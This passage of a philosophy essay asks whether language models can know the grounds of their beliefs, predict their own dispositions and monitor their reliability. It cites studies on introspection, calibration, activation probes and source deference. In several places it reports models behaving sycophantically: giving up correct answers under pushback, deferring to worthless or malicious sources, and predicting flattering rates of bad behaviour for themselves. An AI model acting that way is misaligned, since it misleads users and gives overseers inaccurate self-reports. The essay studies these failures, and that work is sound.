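Later experiments help answer some of these objections. A model cannot have learned from its training data which concept a researcher would later inject, so successful detections show that a report can depend on a passing state. This answers the first two objections well, at least for the minority of trials that succeed. The third and fourth look weaker as objections in principle, because Macar and colleagues found that suppressing refusals reveals an ability that does not show in the model's ordinary answers. But the same finding supports the third objection as a warning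 about models in use, since people normally deal with the trained model without this change.

Imitation is still the most serious worry. A theory of mind helps a thinker know herself only if it is true of her. Models learn theirs mostly from what people have written about people. In both the poem and the addition examples, a good theory of humans gives a false account of a model. Cappelen and Dever can reply that a model might learn a better theory, for example from research on systems like itself. It could then infer its reasons more accurately than people infer theirs. This would satisfy Comșa and Shanahan if the inference depended on the states it described. It would not give the model privileged access, because anyone with the same theory and evidence could draw the same conclusions.

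### Testing for access to grounds

Injection experiments plant a concept in a model, but a concept is not in itself a ground for belief. A model can have "bread" in mind without believing anything about bread, let alone believing it for a reason. Hint tests do involve reasons, but they look at what a model mentions without being asked. Neither kind of experiment takes a belief that a model has formed from ordinary evidence, establishes what the belief is based on, and then asks the model for that basis.

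One could do this with the notice about the closed bridge. Varying its content and prose separately, as McAllister's test suggests, would show which of them the model's belief rests on. One would also show the model a single notice in a separate conversation, so that the testing does not give the answer away, and ask what convinced it. As a further control, suggested by Song and colleagues' method, one could ask a similar model to explain the first model's answer.

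Suppose that 90 per cent of a model's beliefs about such notices rest on their content. If the model always explained its belief by replying "because the notice says so", it would be right 90 per cent of the time without any access to its grounds. It would be wrong in every case where the prose had convinced it and its belief was therefore badly founded. A fair test needs enough of these cases to show whether the model's explanation changes when the real basis does.

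Internalists would disagree with one another about a model that failed this test but was usually right about its reasons. If the model has good evidence that its beliefs mostly rest on good reasons, its standard reply may be a justified true belief about its reason in ordinary cases, which could be all Keeling requires. An access internalist would object that the model had not found its reason by reflection, because it would have given the same reply whatever had produced the belief.

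## Whether a model knows its dispositions and can follow a plan for belief

The planning version of internalism requires a thinker to predict how she will form beliefs, which she may be unable to do even if she can say why she formed her last one. Under Schoenfield's Endorsement premise, a plan is acceptable only if the planner expects good results from whatever she will do after making it. For a language model, it is also not obvious who the planner is.

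### Where a plan can reside

Suppose a developer wants a model to give little credence to anonymous websites. The developer could train the model on examples until it does so, or write the policy into the instructions that accompany every request. The model might also adopt the policy on its own while reasoning about search results, and save it in a file for later.

A model with fixed weights needs extra machinery to keep anything from one request to the next. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a model plus a "harness", a program that builds the model's prompts, calls tools and keeps track of the state of the task. They list further training, text kept in the prompt and an explicit store as ways to give such an agent a memory.

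A trained policy is the developer's plan for the model. The model acquires a disposition through training, but the model need not have any attitude towards the policy.

An instruction is more like a judge's order that a juror disregard a remark. The plan is the judge's until the juror decides to follow it, and even then the remark may sway her. A model can likewise adopt an instructed policy or ignore it. It might also comply without deciding anything, if the instruction just changes its answers.

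A policy that the model arrives at in its own reasoning has the best claim to be its own plan, provided the policy then affects what the model believes. If the model writes "I will not rely on this site" and then trusts the site as much as before, it has only described a plan. If the policy is saved as a note, somebody else may have edited the file, and the model that later reads it may be unable to tell. Whether the note is the system's own plan also depends on whether the thinker includes the stored notes or only the model. If it includes them, the note is a resolution the thinker made earlier. If the thinker is the model alone, the note is closer to an instruction left by a previous run.

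These differences determine who has to make the forecast. A developer who trains a policy into a model must predict what the training will produce, and someone who writes an instruction must predict how the model will respond to it. The model needs to make a forecast only for policies it adopts itself.

### Predicting single answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether models can forecast their own answers. They gave a model a prompt, such as a number sequence to continue, and asked about a property of the answer it would give, such as whether the number would be even or odd. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. They compared this forecast with the answer the model gave to the prompt in a separate conversation. Without training on this task, models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. After training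 on 30,000 such examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on datasets it had not seen rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

The researchers also trained other models on the same record of behaviour. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4 per cent of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6 per cent of the time. When GPT-4o was given more examples of Llama's behaviour, its accuracy levelled off at 35.2 per cent, still below Llama's accuracy in predicting itself.

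In another experiment, they took the version of GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a Claude model. This training included no hypothetical questions. The model's predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time, so it was not just repeating what it had learned about its old behaviour.

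Song and colleagues object that a model's advantage in predicting itself may not reflect introspection. Two models that learn differently or from different data may differ in how well they predict a set of answers, regardless of which model produced them. This explains the experiment with changed behaviour less easily, though that experiment is also less direct.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its own behavior by simulation, working out internally what it would answer and then reporting the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long, doing no better than a simple guess at the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. It would also make the ability less useful for planning, because a model needs a document to simulate its response to it, and a model deciding whether to adopt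 a policy about search results has usually not seen them yet.

One of their negative results concerns a form of sycophancy in which models sometimes abandon an answer when a user hints at another or asks "Are you sure?" After training on a record of its own behaviour, Llama predicted with 74.5 per cent accuracy whether it would give way, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. GPT-4o, trained on the same record, predicted Llama's behaviour with 76.5 per cent accuracy, so Llama had no privileged access to this tendency. That hardly matters for Endorsement, because a planner needs an accurate expectation and may get it the way an observer would. It matters more that Llama first had to be trained on its own record.

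### Predicting general tendencies

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to forecast rates of behaviour instead of single answers. They measured how 12 models from six laboratories behaved on nine evaluations, including sycophancy, demographic bias and lying under pressure. In the sycophancy evaluation, a model had to predict how often it would give up a correct answer under pushback in each of many academic subjects. They compared its forecasts with its actual behaviour and with forecasts that were not specific to that model. A correlation of 0 means the forecast is no guide to where the behaviour is more common, and 1 means it is a perfect guide.

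| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, given its measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A different model, given the same rates | 0.28 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
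| The model on AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| The average behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

More information improved the models' forecasts, but asking about "you" rather than AI agents in general did not. When models could see the test questions, their forecasts fitted their own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fitted other models' behaviour. Asking about "you" mainly made the forecasts more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Frontier models showed no clear improvement, though the interval is too wide to rule out a small one.

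The comparison is less damaging where models all behave alike, because there is then little to know about any particular model. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4 per cent of the reliable variation in which subjects are hard for a model is specific to that model, whereas the figure reaches 97 per cent in some evaluations of agents that use tools. Sycophancy lies in between, and forecasts of it made with the test questions in view added some predictive information beyond the other models' behaviour (a partial correlation of 0.21), although the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

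Both studies can be right. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a property of one short answer may be available while the model is computing that answer, but that no single computation represents a rate across hundreds of situations. They also trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, as Binder and colleagues had done. The models learned to predict what was in the records, but the gains did not transfer to other evaluations. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. This difficulty led Isaacs and Russell to leave beliefs about one's own beliefs out of their model.

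### Describing tendencies that training never named

Jan Betley and colleagues obtained a more encouraging result in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models to behave in particular ways, without any examples of a model describing the behaviour. A model might learn, for example, to choose an even chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. Lindsey recounts that such a model, when asked afterwards how it was disposed to choose between lotteries, answered "Risk-seeking". Other models learned to write insecure code, or to play a game that required steering someone into saying a secret word.

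Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, re-ran all three settings with open-weight models. They classed as self-aware all answers about risk, 82 to 85 per cent of answers about insecure code, and 56 to 72 per cent of answers about the game. The questions were fairly leading. In one, they told the model that it had learned to behave in a particular way when choosing between lotteries, and asked for a one-word answer.

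They also found that adding one fixed pattern to the model's activations reproduced almost the whole effect. One deflationary reading is that the pattern makes both risky choices and the word "risk" more likely, without the model representing any fact about itself. Lindsey thinks a similar finding by Wang and colleagues instead suggests an introspective mechanism like the one that detects injected concepts. The patterns for risk and for insecure code were nearly unrelated, and a pattern from one setting produced self-aware answers in the other only 10 to 22 per cent of the time. The models had therefore not learned a general ability to examine their own tendencies.

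A study by Plunkett and colleagues, which Lindsey also summarises, comes closer to what a planner needs. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices by giving randomly chosen weights to attributes of the options. The models could then report these weights fairly accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training improved their reports. A model that could report in the same way how much weight it gives to a source's reputation and to its prose would know the plan it follows. However, results from choices between consumer goods or lotteries do not show that models can do this, since developers do not install the weights behind ordinary beliefs one at a time.

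Training can also change a model's behaviour without a matching change in how the model describes it. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained a small Llama model to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The model avoided all five in 4 per cent of dishes before training and about 90 per cent afterwards. When asked to list ingredients that a traditional chef would use but it would avoid, the untrained model named 0.48 of the five ingredients on average. After training, the average fell to 0.16 when the model had learned by imitation and 0.07 when it had learned from a reward.

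Yet when Agarwal asked a model which ingredients it would personally use in a dish, its answer predicted its later recipe with 87.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 77.4 per cent for a prediction based only on how often it avoided each ingredient. Although listing ingredients is close to writing the recipe, the case shows how a system might know each conditional in a plan when asked about specific circumstances, but be unable to state the plan.

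A more recent proposal is to train the reporting separately. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) presents a single set of additional weights that learns to make many models describe the known behaviour each was trained to have. If this works, it will be debatable whether the reports express the model's own knowledge or are readings from an instrument its developers attached.

### Following a stated policy about sources

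A juror who expects to disregard a remark and then does so does not need subtle self-knowledge. Likewise, if models reliably followed a policy for belief, they could predict their behavior by reading the policy.

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) measured how far small models depart from this. They added a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (C)" to multiple-choice questions and sampled each model's answer hundreds of times, with and without the hint. They recorded the change in the log-odds of the suggested answer, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the fraction of samples in which the model chose it. Hints from "my dog" shifted the log-odds about as much as hints from "my friend".

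In one experiment they told the model how accurate the source was. Suppose it is right with probability *r*, and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random. It then names C with probability *r* if C is correct and with probability (1 − *r*)/3 if C is not, so a model that conditionalizes should raise the log-odds of C by

log(3*r*/(1 − *r*)).

At *r* = 0.25 the source is no better than chance, and the model should ignore it. Below that, the source's endorsement of C is evidence against C. A model that chose C 25 per cent of the time without the hint should choose it 5 per cent of the time when the source endorsing C is right 5 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent of the time when the source is right 95 per cent of the time.

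Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B both moved towards the suggested answer at every stated accuracy, even zero. As the stated accuracy rose from 5 to 95 per cent, the log-odds should have risen by 5.89. They rose by 1.46 in Qwen (about a quarter of the correct amount) and by 0.40 in Gemma (about 7 per cent).

Describing the source as "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" reduced the average shift to 0.44 in both models, enough to raise an answer's probability from 25 to 34 per cent. The shift for the dog was at least 2, enough to raise it to 71 per cent or more. Explicit warnings not to trust a quoted passage also reduced the effect only partly. The models could use negative information, since "the answer is not (C)" moved them strongly away from C. In some of their written reasoning, they treated the malicious suggestion as an instruction, so part of the shift may be misplaced obedience rather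 than belief.

These models have only a few billion parameters, and larger ones can respond much more to a source's reliability. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) measured how often models followed a misleading cue from a source with a stated track record.

| Model family | Source described as right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
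| GPT | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Claude and Gemma distinguish good sources from bad ones in Schafer's sense, since their answers depend on which kind they are given. Qwen's answers barely depend on this. The figures do not show whether any of the models gave the sources the right weight, which depends on how confident each model was beforehand.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found that GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models followed a source's wrong answer more often when the source's stated accuracy was higher. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, the models tended to side with the source. Telling them that only a private grader, not the user, would see the answer made little difference. This is evidence that the shifts are changes in what the models take to be true rather than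 politeness.

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) adds some evidence from the internals of two models. Telling the models to trust the user over their own knowledge strengthened beliefs supplied by the prompt relative to beliefs learned in training, by 0.49 on the study's scale in Gemma and 0.14 in Llama. Describing the source as reliable instead of unreliable had a smaller effect in the same direction.

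Shapira and colleagues then used system prompts to give models a policy against deferring to the user. The prompts made the models adopt the user's answers less often, but also made them less willing to accept answers from experts, textbooks and tools, which the prompts had not mentioned. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 across the frontier models. In two smaller models, zeroing 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy also reduced both kinds of deference.

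This is a clear instance of the gap Schoenfield describes between making a plan and conforming to it. Someone who writes "do not defer to the user" may get a model that conforms to something more like "change your answer less". A sensible policy could then still lower the model's accuracy, if half of what it would have learned from textbooks was true and useful.

The researchers supplied all of these policies, so the experiments do not show how well a model would keep to a policy it had worked out for itself. The experiments also used multiple-choice questions, so a model could suspend judgment only by varying its answers from one sample to the next.

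### How far updates depart from conditionalization

Researchers have also asked whether models update as conditionalization requires without being told to. In an early study published in 2023, Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson trained small language models on artificial texts and measured their degrees of belief. The models were inconsistent at first, but became more coherent after further training on text they had generated. Today's chatbots are far larger and learn from ordinary text, so those results are mainly of historical interest.

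*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) introduced the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, the correlation between a model's belief updates and those that Bayes' theorem predicts. Across five model families, the coefficient was higher in larger models and in those that did better on standard tests of ability.

However, a model that always updated by a quarter of the right amount would still have a perfect correlation. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) therefore also reports the slope of the relationship, in games where models had to work out an opponent's strategy from a series of moves. The models' updates were roughly Bayesian early on but became less so as the interaction grew longer.

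Other comparisons are hard to interpret. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated a psychological study with GPT-4o and Claude. The models' final probabilities were close to those implied by their own earlier judgments, though they deviated significantly. But 99 per cent of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6 per cent of Claude's were infinite, meaning the models treated the evidence as impossible on one of the two hypotheses. In those cases, they only had to call the other hypothesis certain to agree with Bayes' theorem. *BASIL* (2025), a study of sycophancy, cites earlier work in which models departed further from Bayesian updating than people did.

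When models do update coherently, nothing suggests that they planned to. The coherence seems to be a trained disposition that comes with scale. Horowitz would count it in a model's favour, but having this disposition doesn't enable the model to predict what it will do with the next document.

### Forecasting the plan one will conform to

Suppose a model considers a policy of keeping its answers when a user pushes back without giving reasons. To apply Endorsement, it must estimate how often it will change them anyway. In Blandfort and Pawar's sycophancy evaluation, Llama-3.3-70B predicted a rate of 0 per cent for itself in every subject, although it did sometimes give way. A model with that expectation would approve the policy as though it were certain to follow it. Its approval would satisfy Endorsement, but it would be no better off than the invented system that misjudged its own error rate.

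Models might do better by thinking of themselves as ordinary members of their kind, as Revere's friends thought of him. A model could assume that it will be swayed by confident suggestions, as assistants generally are, and Blandfort and Pawar found that questions about AI agents in general remove most of the flattery. (They did not remove it for Llama in the example they illustrate, where the forecast for assistants in general was also 0 per cent.)

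A model can estimate its own dispositions from those of other models only as far as the models resemble one another. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5, from the same developer and generation, did so 78 per cent of the time. If each had assumed it was typical of the pair, it would have expected a rate of about 50 per cent and been wrong by nearly 30 points. Opus would have had too little confidence that it could follow a policy of holding firm, and Sonnet would have been far too confident. To correct the estimate, each would need a record of its own behaviour, and its behaviour would have to be measured again after any training that used that record.

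## What self-monitoring would have to do

A model that misjudges how easily users sway it could correct the mistake with a record of its own behaviour. Keeping such a record is a form of self-monitoring, which is any process by which a system tracks its own states, dispositions or reliability and can adjust its beliefs accordingly. Versions of internalism differ in what a system would have to track, and one version, mentalism, requires no tracking.

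### What each requirement asks a system to track

Access internalists require a thinker to be able to find out what supports her belief, so a model would have to track the current grounds for its beliefs. After reading the council's notice about the bridge, it would need a process that could detect whether its belief rests on the notice's content or on the official-sounding prose. Keeling's requirement implies the same kind of tracking, because it concerns the reason for which a thinker believes something. Smithies requires less of the model itself, since an idealised counterpart does the reflecting.

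The planning requirement gives a system reason to track its error rates, because it needs them to forecast a plan's results. A single overall rate is a poor basis for these forecasts. A model that judges 80 per cent of sources correctly might be right about 95 per cent of scientific papers but only 50 per cent of product reviews, and a plan for choosing a vacuum cleaner should use the rate for reviews.

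A planner also has reason to check whether its beliefs conform to its plan. Schoenfield's Endorsement premise concerns only what the planner expects, so a system could satisfy it without checking. But the expectation needs some support, and one formed before the model's latest training may be out of date. One could check by giving the model the same claim in two separate conversations, attributed to a named expert in one and an anonymous website in the other, and seeing whether its credences differ as planned. The same test is relevant to Schafer's constraint, which depends on the situations a model can distinguish.

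A system could do well at one of these tasks and badly at the others. It might know that it believes the bridge is closed because of the notice, but not know how often such notices are wrong.

Mentalism does not require self-monitoring, because two models in the same mental states have equally rational beliefs even if only one of them can inspect those states. A running monitor can still matter to a mentalist, since its results may become new mental states that give the model reason to doubt its beliefs. Pollock's norms require only causal sensitivity, not monitoring, except where he says that slow, introspectible reasoning must override quick modules.

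### What a monitor is worth

The invented model that reads web sources shows how much a monitor could help. Out of every 1,000 sources, it classifies 675 as reliable, 475 correctly and 200 wrongly. Its best plan has an expected inaccuracy of 0.164.

Now add a monitor that examines the sources the model has read as reliable. It flags 70 per cent of the unreliable ones and 10 per cent of the reliable ones, so on average it flags 140 of the 200 and 47.5 of the 475. The model can now treat three groups differently:

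- Read as reliable and flagged: 187.5 sources, of which 47.5 are reliable. The best credence is 47.5/187.5, or 0.253.
- Read as reliable and not flagged: 487.5 sources, of which 427.5 are reliable. The best credence is 427.5/487.5, or 0.877.
- Read as unreliable: 325 sources, of which 25 are reliable. The best credence is still 0.077.

If a share *p* of a group is reliable and the model's credence is also *p*, its expected inaccuracy for that group is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). Weighting each group by its size gives

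0.1875 × 0.253 × 0.747 + 0.4875 × 0.877 × 0.123 + 0.325 × 0.077 × 0.923 = 0.035 + 0.053 + 0.023 = 0.111.

The 675 sources that the model classifies as reliable contribute 0.141 to the total without the monitor and 0.088 with it. The contribution falls because the monitor lets the model replace a single credence of 0.704 with two credences, one much lower and one much higher.

A flag unrelated to the model's errors gives no gain. If the monitor flags 30 per cent of the sources in each category, it flags 142.5 reliable sources and 60 unreliable ones. The best credence for a flagged source is then 142.5/202.5, or 0.704. It is the same for an unflagged source, so the expected inaccuracy stays at 0.164. At any flagging rate, a monitor helps only if it responds to something that differs between the model's correct and incorrect readings.

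A model with a monitor also still needs accurate estimates of its own error rates. Suppose the model has accurate estimates of how often the monitor flags each kind of source, but still estimates that it misreads only 5 per cent of unreliable sources. It will then give flagged sources a credence of 0.731 and unflagged ones a credence of 0.983, both too high.

| Expected inaccuracy | Believes it misreads 5% of unreliable sources | Knows it misreads 40% |
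|---|---|---|
| Without the monitor | 0.205 | 0.164 |
| With the monitor | 0.160 | 0.111 |

The misinformed model now has evidence that something is wrong. By the model's own figures, the monitor should flag 13 per cent of the sources the model reads as reliable, but it flags 28 per cent. The discrepancy alone doesn't show whether the model's readings are less accurate than it estimated, the monitor is oversensitive, or unreliable sources have become more common. To find out, the model would need some sources whose reliability it could establish independently.

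### Calibration

Real monitors usually give a degree of confidence instead of a flag. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90 per cent confident in 60 of its answers and gets 48 of those right (80 per cent). It is 60 per cent confident in the other 40 and gets 28 right (70 per cent). The gap is 10 points in each group, so the expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by group size, is 0.10. The model's average confidence is 78 per cent and it is right 76 per cent of the time, so these averages alone would make it look almost perfectly calibrated.

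A calibrated system can still be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If the model had said "76 per cent" every time, its calibration error would have been 0, but nobody could have used its confidence to decide which answers to check. A common measure of this ability is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The monitor in the source example has an AUROC of 0.80 for the sources it examines.

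In that example, a false belief about error rates makes the model badly calibrated. Once that belief is corrected, the model is calibrated with or without the monitor, and the monitor only helps separate correct readings from incorrect ones.

### Asking a model how sure it is

The simplest method is to ask the model to assess its own answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) was an early and influential study of whether models can do this. According to *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), it found that models could express calibrated confidence when prompted appropriately. The models tested in the 2022 study are now far out of date.

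Later models are often overconfident. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on several sets of questions and found that they were 88 per cent confident on average but right 79 per cent of the time. The models were overconfident on hard material, such as logic puzzles from a law school admission test, and underconfident on easy science questions. People show the same pattern. A likely explanation is that confidence follows difficulty only loosely, so accuracy falls further than confidence as questions get harder.

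To vary difficulty without changing the subject, Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and an age they had already reached. The models also had to state the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. For guesses that had to be within one year, the average stated probability was 34.2 per cent, while the true figure, based on life tables, was 9.6 per cent. Models trained to reason in writing had a much lower average calibration error across the task, at 0.037 against 0.150 for the others.

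Brier scores varied widely among the 15 models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some questions could be answered only by someone who had been there, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A model that guessed among four options and stated 25 per cent confidence each time would average 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. The Brier score also rewards correct answers, so these scores do not measure calibration alone.

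A model's stated confidence may match its accuracy on one task but not on another. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models a short quiz about charts. GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9 and was right 97.1 per cent of the time, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8 and was right only 84.3 per cent of the time. In a harder test, six models searched folders of invented financial documents for answers. Adding irrelevant documents lowered the accuracy of all six by between 4 and 18 points, and Sánchez reports that models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. This test had only 41 questions, and some of its conclusions depend on how the answers were graded.

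A model's stated confidence is an estimate of whether its answer is right, but it does not identify the grounds for that answer. Sánchez proposes that models also supply a "receipt" for each claim, tracing the claim to the document that supports it. A receipt is closer to what access internalists want, and anyone can check it. But it establishes only that the support exists, since a model that believed the notice because of its prose could still produce a valid receipt.

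### Repeated answers and internal activations

Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and see how far the answers agree. If a model gives the same birth year in nine answers out of ten, it is probably more reliable than if it gives six different years. This needs no access to the model's internals, but it multiplies the computation and misses errors that the model makes every time, such as always accepting a claim because it is written in technical language.

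*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tested a version of this method that measures how far a model's internal states spread out when it writes several programs for the same problem. This version had no consistent advantage over methods that run the model once to judge a program.

A third approach trains a small classifier to predict from a model's activations whether its answer will be right. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, read the activations after a model had processed a question but before it had begun to answer. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to get right, did the same for those it got wrong, and scored new questions by where they fell along the line between the two averages. They fitted the classifier on trivia questions and then tried it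 on other subjects. They compared it with the model's stated confidence and with an outside predictor that saw only the text of the question. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of their six models:

| Method | Trivia | Countries of cities | Olympic medals | Mathematical word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on activations | 0.826 | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.499 |
| Stated confidence | 0.580 | 0.694 | 0.665 | 0.598 |
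| Predictor that sees only the question | 0.759 | 0.672 | 0.568 | 0.573 |

The classifier held up well on unfamiliar facts and failed completely on the word problems. For the other five models, the outside predictor beat the classifier on trivia, but it lost more of its advantage when the subject changed. The activations therefore seem to contain information about the model's own competence that is not in the question. Some of this information affects what models do, because the questions they answered with "I don't know" usually had very low scores.

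Results on computer code are similar. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a classifier applied to a model's hidden state before it wrote any code predicted success with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 when predicting from prompt length alone. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that such predictions can weaken when a model reasons at length. For one model working at high effort, a simple classifier scored 0.64 and a more complex one scored 0.76.

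The study by Campos and colleagues comes closest to the source example, because the model first gives a verdict and the monitor then has to predict whether the verdict is right. Two models judged programs that they had written themselves. Their verdicts were only moderately accurate, between 57 and 74 per cent when right and wrong programs counted equally. The researchers compared several monitors, including one that reads only a small part of the activations. To find this part, they copied pieces of the model's internal state from one run into another until they had located a piece that controlled the verdict. These are the AUROCs for Qwen3-Coder-30B:

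| Monitor | Same programming language | New programming language | New set of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the model's verdict | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.552 |
| Classifier on all activations at one layer | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.480 |
| Classifier on the part that controls the verdict | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.485 |

None of these monitors reaches the 0.80 of the invented one. The narrower classifier did best on a new language, but both classifiers did slightly worse than chance when the problems changed from programming puzzles to practical tasks. When the problems changed from practical tasks to puzzles, the narrower one scored 0.695. The narrower classifier had no significant advantage with the other model, gpt-oss-20b.

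The monitors were also better at recognising problems on which the model's verdicts were unreliable than at picking out the programs it had misjudged. The trained monitors for Qwen scored only about 0.62 when comparing two verdicts on the same problem in a new language. A planner could use such a monitor to track error rates by kind of situation, but it would help much less with deciding whether one particular belief is well founded.

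### Whether models act on their confidence

A monitor can improve a model's beliefs only if the model uses its output. One way to test this is to let the model abstain from answering. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses *c* points and abstaining earns nothing. A model whose probability of being right is *p* should answer only if *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) is above zero, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). If an error loses four points, the threshold is 0.8. At that threshold, the model in the source example could vouch for the 487.5 unflagged sources in every 1,000 with its monitor, but for none without it, because its confidence would then never exceed 0.704.

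Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked GPT-4o 1,000 difficult factual questions with four answer choices and no option to abstain. They measured its confidence from the probability it gave its chosen answer, which they corrected using separate questions. They then asked the same questions again with an option to abstain. The model was more likely to abstain when its confidence had been lower the first time, and confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or wording did. Because the researchers measured confidence before they offered the option, the result is good evidence that the model's decisions depend on something like confidence.

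GPT-4o was not very efficient at abstaining from questions it would get wrong. It was right 63.7 per cent of the time when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6 per cent of questions, but its accuracy on the rest rose only to 69.1 per cent. For every 100 questions, it avoided 22.9 wrong answers but also lost 33.7 right ones. The instructions had encouraged it to abstain by falsely warning that some questions might have no correct answer.

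In a further experiment, Kumaran and colleagues changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B. Pushing them towards a pattern for low confidence made the model abstain 66.5 per cent of the time, and pushing them the other way reduced this to 7 per cent. The researchers conclude that confidence causes the decision to answer or abstain. But they built the pattern by comparing cases where the model strongly preferred answering over abstaining with cases where it barely preferred answering. The pattern could partly encode willingness to abstain, which would make the result much less surprising.

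The last experiment tests conformity to a plan. The researchers told GPT-4o to answer only if it was more than a certain percentage confident, and varied the percentage. The model abstained more as the threshold rose, but it did not follow the instruction exactly. The formula they fitted to its behaviour implies that at a confidence of *C* per cent, the model is equally likely to answer or abstain when the stated threshold is

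1.80*C* − 97.6.

At 80 per cent confidence, the formula gives a threshold of about 46. The model was already abstaining half the time at that threshold, though it should have answered at any threshold below 80. To have an even chance of answering at a threshold of 80, it needed a confidence of about 99 per cent. These figures measure the gap between making a plan and conforming to it, and anyone who knows the formula can allow for that gap. A developer who wants the model to start answering at around 80 per cent confidence should give it a threshold of 46, much as the person who is always late should plan to leave at 10:00. Other models needed different corrections. DeepSeek gave its own confidence and the stated threshold roughly equal weight, while Gemma gave its confidence too little.

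Some of the mismatch may arise because the model uses a different kind of confidence from the one the researchers measured. When they separately asked models how sure they were, the models' stated confidence helped predict abstention even after they controlled for the other measure, though it predicted correctness less well. A model can therefore monitor itself and act on the result while relying partly on the less accurate of two signals.

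### Monitors that share the system's errors

The results on unfamiliar material matter because a monitor can do harm if a system relies on it too much. Suppose the model in the source example meets a new kind of website whose technical language misleads the monitor as well. The monitor now flags only 10 per cent of unreliable sources, the same share as of reliable ones. If the model had this information, it would ignore the flags, and its expected inaccuracy would return to 0.164. If it goes on giving 0.877 to unflagged sources and 0.253 to flagged ones, its expected inaccuracy rises to 0.196, which is worse than having no monitor.

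People can face the same problem. In the café example, a person's uncertainty is as hard for her to identify as the stranger's face. Isaacs and Russell point out that checking whether she feels sure that she feels sure does not help her. Introspection gives her no independent information, however often she repeats it.

A system can add a second monitor to check the first, a third to check the second, and so on. In the source example, a second monitor with the same error rates as the first, but independent mistakes, would lower the expected inaccuracy from 0.111 to 0.087, while an exact copy of the first would not lower it at all. If accuracy is the aim, this regress is harmless, because the system can stop at any point and miss only the next, smaller gain.

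The regress is more serious for anyone who thinks a system may rely on a monitor only if it has checked the monitor, since each check would itself need checking and no finite system could finish. Lewis Carroll's Achilles has the same problem with the tortoise, and Bergmann raises it for access internalism. Pollock would trust a monitor by default and stop trusting it given evidence that it has gone wrong. That evidence can come from outside the system, for instance from running programs that a model has judged correct, but the system then has to rely on its own reading of the test results.

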